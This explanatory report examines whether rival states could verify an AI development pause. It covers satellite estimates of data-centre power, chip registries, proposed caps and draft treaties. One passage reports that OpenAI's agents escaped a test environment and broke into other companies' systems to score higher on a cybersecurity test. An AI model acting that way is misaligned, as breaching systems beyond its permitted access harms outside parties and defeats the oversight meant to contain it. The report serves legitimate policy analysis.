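# Could rival states enforce a pause on AI development? What monitoring of data centres, chips and algorithms can show

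## What a pause would limit, and what each side would need to know

A pause on AI development is an agreement to halt or limit the development of more capable AI models. Most proposals for one centre on the United States and China, because most work on frontier models (the most capable of their day) takes place there. Neither government trusts the other, so an agreement would need to give each a way to check whether the other was complying. The evidence available to them depends on how developers make a model.

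### How developers make a frontier model

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training until the model's output fits the examples it receives. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and other data. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but still needs refining. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. In post-training, developers refine the base model, for example by setting it problems in mathematics or programming and rewarding correct solutions (reinforcement learning). Inference is the use of the finished model, which happens every time someone asks it a question.

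All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation available to a developer, which depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are and how long they run. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second. Because chips differ a great deal, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

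Pre-training is the stage that most needs large data centres, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results while they work on the same model. In July 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, expected frontier training to require data centres drawing 5 gigawatts in 2028, several times the output of a large nuclear reactor. Inference is easier to split up because users' questions can be processed independently, and Anthropic expected it to run on a broad network of sites. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because much of it is inference, in which the model produces attempts at a problem. Distributed training, in which many separate groups of chips linked by ordinary networks train one model, would make pre-training less dependent on very large sites.

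A pause that banned only large pre-training runs would miss a growing share of capability gains. The safety report finds that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone. A ban on new pre-training runs at the start of that period would have allowed all of these models.

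The final training run is a small part of what a developer does with its chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. These are shares of spending. Shares of computation may differ, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. Still, an inspector who looked only for one enormous run would miss most of the research that makes the run worth doing.

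Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using about 10% to 15%. An agreement that covered only those five developers would leave a lot of hardware outside it.

### Pauses, slowdowns and caps

People use "pause" to mean different things. The March 2023 open letter that made the idea famous asked for six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have decades in mind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The limit is strict enough to rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a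 Chinese model released in January 2025, which they estimate used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

In a slowdown, progress continues at a limited rate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A cap limits some input to AI development without regulating what developers do within that limit. The investor Albert Wenger proposes one in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026), under which the United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build.

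What a pause limits determines what each side has to check. To check a cap on construction, a government mostly has to count data centres and estimate their power. A ban on large training runs is harder to check because the government has to know what the chips inside are doing. An agreed maximum rate of improvement would require each government to know how good the other's unreleased models were, which both would be very reluctant to reveal.

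A country can also slow down alone. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls one version of this "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead uses some of its advantage to do safety work. Carlsmith points out that this needs nobody else's consent but lasts only as long as the lead. Scher and colleagues think an American pause without China might gain around six months. A longer pause would require an agreement and a way to verify that each side is complying.

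### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose the two governments agree that neither will open another data centre larger than 100 megawatts. Later, an American analyst comparing satellite pictures of a Chinese industrial park notices new rows of cooling units beside a warehouse. The analyst is monitoring, which means collecting evidence about what another state is doing. The analyst's colleagues then have to decide whether the warehouse is a forbidden data centre, a smaller permitted one, or a factory that needs a lot of cooling. This is verification, which means judging from the evidence whether a state is keeping the agreement. If they conclude that China has broken it, Washington might demand an inspection, impose sanctions or resume its own construction. These are forms of enforcement, which covers whatever a state does to deter or respond to a violation.

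Detection, identification and response can fail separately. The analyst may never see the warehouse, or may see it and mistake it for a factory. Even if the analyst identifies it correctly, the government may have no response it is willing to use.

States can use satellites and intercepted communications to monitor a rival without its cooperation. Arms-control negotiators call such methods national technical means. Chip accounting and workload verification work much better with cooperation. Chip accounting keeps a checked record of how many AI chips factories have made, who holds them and where they are. Workload verification checks what a set of chips is computing, for instance whether they are training a model or serving users. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, judges that no workload verification technology is mature and that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people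 in the world work on them.

The speed of monitoring matters as much as its accuracy. Breakout time is the period a violator needs, from its first forbidden step, to gain an advantage that nobody can undo. If a secret training programme takes six months to produce such an advantage, and the other side takes eight months to find the programme and agree on what it has found, the agreement fails even though the monitoring detected the violation.

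### Five factors, one of them visible

A violator is after a more capable model, and a rough measure of the means to build one is effective compute. This is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. It breaks down into five factors:

**effective compute = power supplied to the chips × computation per unit of energy × share of capacity used × time × algorithmic efficiency**

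Multiplying power, which is energy per second, by the number of FLOP a chip performs per unit of energy gives the site's top speed in FLOP per second. No developer reaches top speed, so the third factor is the fraction of it that goes into the work in question. Multiplying by the running time in seconds gives total FLOP. The last factor is a plain number that equals 1 at the reference date and rises with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that give the same capability for less compute.

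| Factor | Unit | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power supplied to the chips | watts | Yes, at large sites, where cooling equipment and power connections appear in satellite pictures. |
| Computation per unit of energy | FLOP per joule | No, because it depends on which chips are under the roof, though sales records may offer clues. |
| Share of capacity used | fraction | Hardly, since heat from a site shows that the chips are running but not how efficiently or on what. |
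| Time | seconds | In part: an outsider can tell how long a site has operated, but not when a particular training run began. |
| Algorithmic efficiency | plain number | No, because it consists of code and of what researchers know. |

Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site of that size holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the site's is about 10^19. Denain and Wu assume that developers achieve 15% to 35% of such chips' top speed in pre-training. At 30%, the site would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four days. It would need more than five years to match the largest known training run, that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Whether a site just large enough for satellites to find reliably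 is dangerous therefore depends heavily on where the agreement sets its limit.

The identity also shows how a state could keep to a limit on power and still move ahead. In a hypothetical case with modest numbers, a state installs chips that do twice as much computation per unit of energy, raises the share of capacity it uses from 15% to 35%, and finds methods that halve the compute a given capability needs. Its effective compute per day rises more than ninefold, but satellite pictures from before and after might look exactly the same. The state could also run its training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

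### Why the question became live in 2026

Until recently people did nearly all AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May. On a standard exercise in speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude's average improvement rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in under a year. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Staff still chose which problems to work on. Use of AI in research has kept growing since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 includes an estimate that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

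Most proposals for a pause would leave inference alone, but a data centre in which AI agents run experiments for a developer is using inference to do AI research. That research makes algorithms more efficient, which satellite images cannot show. Anthropic worries that this trend could lead to "recursive self-improvement", in which a system can design and train its own successor. It wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, noted that the company's discussion of a pause never mentions China, whose participation he thinks is both necessary and unlikely.

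On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its model training in response.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers argue that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to back joint work with other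 countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signers do not all agree, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several with doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than a panic.

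"Pacing" is also a vague word, as IFP complains. IFP's version would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. Once a developer crossed one, its chips and staff would be steered towards safety work or wider use of existing models. AI might still improve faster than it does today. But someone would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work inside a running data centre. IFP warns that without better verification technology, pacing could amount to a plain pause.

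There are three main positions on what to do. Wenger and others would cap the construction of data centres, because large ones are easy to find and even a coarse limit would slow a violator down. Scher and colleagues would monitor every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and also restrict research, since better algorithms would otherwise keep raising capability. The third camp expects no deal to hold and wants the United States to stay ahead instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated its premise on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (reported in Center for American Progress, 2026).

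## The case for capping data-centre construction, and what satellites can check

Of the three positions, Albert Wenger's cap on additional gigawatts is the easiest to check. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, published in August 2026, Wenger calls such an agreement "coarse but verifiable". The reasoning is that two governments that distrust each other are more likely to keep a crude rule they can check than a precise one they can't.

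### Why a limit on gigawatts could slow AI down

Wenger expects the next stage of the race to be recursive self-improvement, and thinks it depends heavily on adding a lot of capacity. Presumably this is because AI agents that do research run on chips, as do the experiments they design, so a developer that cannot get more power will struggle to run many more of either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would grow slightly more than fivefold in two years, so a two-year freeze would leave the largest site with about a fifth of the power it would otherwise have had.

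A cap on construction can also be checked with rough measurements. A state gains very little by exceeding its quota by a tenth. It gains a lot by doubling its capacity, but an analyst whose estimates are often a third too high or too low would still notice that. Limits on training runs don't allow for this much error, because a forbidden run might use only a small share of a country's chips.

Wenger also thinks the companies would benefit from slowing down together, although any company that stopped alone would lose its place. He argues that businesses are years away from making full use of current models, so the returns to racing are shrinking while the cost keeps growing. He accepts that a slowdown would probably cause the stock market to fall, but prefers a managed fall now to a larger one later. The companies' building plans suggest that they disagree about the returns, although Wenger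 could reply that companies caught in a race would build anyway.

How much a cap would slow them depends on what else is holding them back. *A bend in the trajectory* (Munis, 2026) reports that American developers added 25 gigawatts of planned projects in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before, because power grids were nearing their limits. A quota above what the grid can supply would have no effect, and Wenger gives no figure for the quota. He would also let other countries that join build more gigawatt-scale sites to serve their own populations, so the agreement would need a rule for American or Chinese companies that rent capacity abroad.

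### The parallel with nuclear safeguards

Wenger responds to the problem of distrust by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either. His model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. States declare their nuclear sites and the agency verifies the declarations. It keeps accounts of nuclear material and uses seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. Its inspectors visit declared sites routinely and can ask for access at short notice when something looks suspicious.

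For AI, the declared sites would be data centres of a gigawatt or more, and a new body would inspect them. The proposal also calls for accounts of processors and memory chips, so it does not rely on satellites alone. Wenger thinks both tasks are easier than their nuclear counterparts, because a gigawatt data centre is more conspicuous than an enrichment plant and advanced chips pass through a supply chain with a few chokepoints.

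The IAEA's full safeguards apply to countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited each other's arsenals through separate treaties, which they checked largely with their own satellites and, later, with inspections. These treaties are a closer model for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest borrowing two features of START, the American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons: a promise not to interfere with the other side's monitoring, and an exchange of data. In a data-centre agreement, the promise might mean a ban on putting roofs over cooling equipment. The nuclear treaties were not permanent, however, and the last one between the United States and Russia has now expired.

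The IAEA's working methods transfer more easily. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency uses satellite pictures to check what states have told it and to plan inspections. It also checks that nuclear plants match their designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes the same check for data centres, to make sure nobody has built a hidden room for undeclared chips. Security cameras, which the agency uses to guard against tampering, are already standard in data centres.

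However, Wenger's threshold of one gigawatt is much too high. At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres, whose computing equipment had a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Only two, both American, were above one gigawatt by that measure, and together they held about 15% of the total. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 170 megawatts. A country could add ten sites of 900 megawatts without declaring any of them. Satellites can measure much smaller sites than that, so the threshold could come down to 100 megawatts or less and the scheme would still be simple.

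### From cleared land to a figure in megawatts

An estimate begins with finding the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that its researchers learn of most data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases. These sources often give only a town or county. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite pictures for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

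Analysts then work out when construction began and how far it has got. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent pictures with pixels ten metres across, enough to show land clearing and large new buildings. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation that also analyses pictures of nuclear sites, sets out the usual order of work. Builders clear the site, lay out the halls, pour foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and cladding, and install cooling and electrical equipment before they commission the building. Pictures of the foundations may show where the rows of computer racks will stand, which the roof later hides.

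A large building with a flat pale roof could be a data centre or a warehouse, so analysts look at what surrounds it. Trucks and loading bays suggest a warehouse. A data centre has cooling units with fans on top, a row of emergency diesel generators in container-like boxes along one side, and a nearby substation that brings in power from the grid. American substations are usually open grey lots full of metal frames, while Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it.

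Cooling equipment is the best evidence of how much computing a data centre is doing, since practically all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. A rack of recent Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans inside the hall cannot remove that much heat, so liquid carries it away from the chips and equipment outside releases it into the air. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers, which work like refrigerators, have many small ones. Counting the small fans requires satellite images in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground.

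Epoch AI compared the size, fans and capacity of hundreds of cooling products, so that its analysts can estimate a unit's capacity from its appearance. The rest is arithmetic:

**IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

IT power is the maximum that the computing equipment can draw. Lighting and power supplies also give off heat, so the analysts divide the total heat by an overhead factor to remove that share. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and 1.4 for others.

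At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building stated that the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Data centres below roughly 10 megawatts are hard to identify in satellite images because their cooling equipment can look like that of ordinary buildings. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

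The analysts then estimate compute from power, a step the images do not help with. They divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server around it. When they do not know which chip a site uses, they infer it from who owns the site, what that company was buying at the time, and an assumed three-month delay between sale and installation.

### What the pictures showed in Ajman and Memphis

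FAS tried the method on two sites to compare company statements with what was on the ground. The first was in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data centre with 20 halls. The study used free or publicly viewable pictures taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 picture from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows large parts of the foundations still missing. The steel was not finished in the 18 days between, because pictures from August show the metal framework only nearing completion and the eastern end of the building still bare foundation. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by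 "steel structures". The company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

The second site was Colossus 1, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, Tennessee. Memphis's public utility had published a satellite picture labelling one substation as 8 megawatts and another as 150. FAS saw a third substation about the same size as the larger one and inferred another 150 megawatts. The utility's announcement confirmed this.

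Pictures of Memphis also exposed a violation. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but pictures taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. It later received a permit for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite picture from October 2025 shows 12. This is a small example of how a cap would need to work, with outsiders checking compliance with a limit and the violator backing down. But it happened in a country where anyone can charter a plane, look up a permit and complain to a regulator.

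A larger discrepancy appeared at xAI's next site, Colossus 2. On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that it was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* compared this claim with satellite pictures, which showed roughly 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 239 megawatts on that date, and at 946 megawatts only in June. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and customers, but under a cap they would have reasons to understate it. Analysts could check those claims in the same way, by counting cooling units in satellite pictures.

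### How far off the estimates are

By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, came second with 1,037 megawatts. Earlier in the month, their positions were reversed.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, this gives a range from 890 to about 1,740 megawatts. An inspector could use the estimate to show that the site was far above 500 megawatts, but not to prove that it exceeded 1 gigawatt. A treaty would have to account for this margin of error when setting its limits and send inspectors to sites whose estimates fall close to them.

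The evidence for the factor of 1.4 is decent but thin. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained a site's real cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as a count of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the researchers adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so it may be less accurate on new sites. Equipment specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When the researchers mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

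When analysts add up their estimates for a whole country, some of the overestimates and underestimates at individual sites cancel out. But a mistaken assumption about a design that one company uses everywhere skews the estimates for all its sites in the same direction, so those errors add up.

Estimates of American data centres also benefit from public records, such as air-quality permits that list generators. At Colossus 2, the researchers could compare their count of chillers and turbines with a filing in which the company told investors how many processors it had and how much power they used. China makes fewer such records available, so Huawei's campus at Horinger is a better test of what a rival could find out without them.

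Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the clearing of the land to October 2023. The first AI building was running by June 2025, which the researchers inferred from coloured smears on some of the cooling-tower fans. These smears appear when a fan turns while the satellite is taking the picture. In March 2026 the researchers saw water vapour above the first building's towers but none above those of a newer building, which still had a crane over it, and concluded that the newer one was not yet working at full capacity. By August three buildings were in operation. The researchers left out one part of the campus because it had too little cooling for AI.

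Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the cooling equipment on the campus's four densely cooled buildings suggests a capacity of 286 megawatts. Cross-checks gave 304 megawatts based on the substation and 230 based on the backup generators, which is good agreement for estimates from satellite images. But Epoch AI credits the four buildings with only 216 megawatts once the last of them opens, because it multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in the area that are occupied. Satellites cannot confirm this occupancy figure, which comes from a Chinese source and lowers the estimate by a quarter.

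Measuring a known site is also easier than finding an unknown one. Huawei itself announced the Horinger campus. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, but their finding rests on a single image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample. FAS warns that picking out even very large data centres without knowing where to look may not be feasible, because the buildings can be too generic. Both can be right, because a classifier can recognise every data centre in a set of test pictures and still raise thousands of false alarms across a country the size of China. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts than either group, but outsiders don't know how much better they are at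 finding data centres.

### Heat and electricity

Thermal cameras add some evidence that ordinary pictures lack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates infrared monitoring as feasible within a year, and notes that a working data centre may stay in a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal pictures with 3.5-metre pixels, writes in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can show when a site starts up, sometimes weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu is describing its own product, but the physics is sound. The limitation is that many other industrial sites are also hot, including the blast furnaces and cement kilns that SatVu plans to watch too, according to DataCentreNews UK.

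Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws a large and steady load, but aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 of these mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues describe how a rival could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices to measure activity on the grid. Given a site's energy use, an analyst can estimate roughly how many FLOP it has performed, though only well enough to catch large violations.

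A site with its own power supply may hardly appear in grid records. At the Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia, the Chinese company Envision is building wind farms and batteries to supply more than 60% of the electricity for the first two phases, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. But wind farms are easy to see from space, and an analyst who noticed 420 megawatts of turbines with no obvious customer would have reason to look for one.

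### What stays inside the building

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware, argued in late 2024 that satellites are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the type and number of chips and the power they use are hard to determine from images. FAS agrees about the chips but argues that images can still be used to check construction and rough capacity.

The type of chip matters even under a simple cap. Dividing Epoch AI's figures for computing power by those for electrical power gives about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Colossus 2 and about 480 at Horinger. If both countries received the same quota in gigawatts and filled it with these chips, the United States would get about two and a half times as much compute. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for more gigawatts to compensate. If China's chips then caught up, or either side put better chips into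 its existing buildings, the agreed balance of compute would shift in a way satellites could not detect.

Satellite images also do not show how heavily the chips are used. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers typically consume an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports an estimate by the Internet company Tencent that computing centres in China used less than 30% of their graphics processors on average. If Tencent is right, Chinese operators could more than double their useful computing without any new construction.

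Satellites also can't show what the computing is for or who the customer is. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. One of the world's larger AI sites passed from one frontier developer to another with no visible change to the roof. The tenant's identity doesn't matter for a cap on gigawatts, but it would matter to a government that wanted to know which company was close to a breakthrough.

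Some data centres lack the usual outward signs. A building of Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. Galaxy's cooling system has no conventional central chillers, although its heat still has to leave the site. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could hide a site by putting it underground or releasing its heat into a lake.

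Converting an existing industrial building is an easier way to avoid notice. xAI did this with Colossus 1, though not for secrecy, and installed 100,000 graphics processors in a disused appliance factory in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. A conversion skips the stages that are easiest to see from orbit, clearing the land and putting on the roof, so only the cooling and power equipment can reveal the data centre.

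### How much warning construction gives

A gigawatt data centre takes a long time to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation for the large sites Epoch AI tracks. For most of that time the site uses no compute. A government that spots forbidden land clearing can complain, demand an inspection and prepare a response before the violator has trained anything there. Few other kinds of cheating on an AI agreement would give so much notice. A large site also needs thousands of builders, any of whom might disclose the project.

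Recent projects have come in at the fast end of the range or below it:

| Site | Starting point | Time to first operation | Initial size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Empty land | About 20 months | 42 MW | Epoch AI |
| Envision Galaxy | New campus | Under 12 months | 120 MW | Tom's Hardware |
| Colossus 2 | Existing building and cleared land | Under 8 months | 239 MW | Epoch AI |
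| Colossus 1 | Disused factory | About 4 months | 100,000 processors | Data Centre Magazine |

None of these builders was trying to deceive a treaty partner, and secrecy would probably have slowed them down. But four months is little time for a government to notice a change, convince itself and then convince its allies. An agreement could give more warning by requiring each side to declare new sites before clearing the land. Any undeclared construction with large cooling units would then be a violation, even before the power came on.

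### The capacity already running

A cap on additional gigawatts would leave every existing data centre in operation. Colossus 2 alone has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Running at 30% of top speed, they could repeat the training of Grok 4, the largest run on public record, in about two weeks, or complete a run more than 25 times as large in a year. In practice, several companies share the site and it does other work as well, but a cap would not stop its owner from using the whole site for one training run.

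The same goes for whole countries. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a government could redirect chips from serving customers to training and research without building anything. This might not take long if the chips sat in a few large sites under one owner. Developers would also keep improving their algorithms with the compute they had.

Wenger does not say whether his cap would count sites already under construction. The five largest that Epoch AI expects to be finished by 2028 would together reach about 9.1 gigawatts of IT power. Companies have committed billions of dollars to them and would lobby to exempt them from any quota. If the cap excluded such sites, frontier capacity could keep growing quickly for another year or two after both presidents had signed.

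Wenger claims only that a cap would bring a significant delay. A tight quota that included projects already under way could do that by stopping the next few doublings in the size of the largest sites. To hold AI at roughly its current level, the two governments would also have to close some existing data centres or restrict what they compute. Satellites could help to confirm a closure, since the fans would stop and the building would cool, but checking restrictions on computation would require inspectors inside the data centres.

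## The case for a treaty on chips and research, checked by inspectors

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. It would put inspectors inside data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, though they accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry money and end the American lead. A cap on construction would leave existing data centres running, so the treaty would limit what AI chips may do, wherever they are, and ban some research on better algorithms.

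Choussat and Khoja (2026), who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, propose stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies to watch the research itself. Their paper, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, calls this "whole-lab inspection".

### What the draft treaty would ban and what it would allow

The treaty would require permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and ban larger ones. Scher and colleagues kept these figures in the version they presented at a 2026 conference.

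A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Without it, a developer could keep improving a powerful old model, much as OpenAI did when it built several generations on GPT-4o. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each. They have released many of these models openly, so no treaty could stop people from running them. But a large modification needs a lot of chips, which inspectors could monitor.

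Before a training run in the permitted band, the developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

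People could still use existing models, and companies could keep their chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The technical body could also exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP.

Allowing existing models to run has become riskier since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much, and this limitation made monitoring easier. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. The treaty would still ban research on better algorithms, but inspectors would have to tell whether an AI agent was doing that research or serving customers, and the same model might do both on the same chips. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

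### Why the limits are so low

Training Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model either. Setting the limit too low would deprive the world of some useful AI, but setting it too high might allow an irreversible disaster. They also want a margin for algorithmic progress that happens despite the ban.

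The limits on training also have to fit the limit on unregistered chips, which is 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed to 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and would achieve half of that:

**16 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 50% = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second**

At this speed, an unregistered group would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register their chips.

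By the same calculation, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Occasional visits would therefore not work at large sites, so the treaty provides for continuous monitoring.

### Registering the chips and moving them

Each government would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit, move it to a declared site and register it. The register would list the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available and how they are connected. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

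Large data centres could mostly stay where they are. Groups of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into bigger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues' own timetable is slower than the one in the treaty text. They expect authorities to find sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. The smallest groups of chips would take two years. Large sites hold most of the chips, which makes the delay less serious. But Scher and colleagues concede that groups below 100 may be quite difficult to find, and a government that wanted to hide chips would have a head start.

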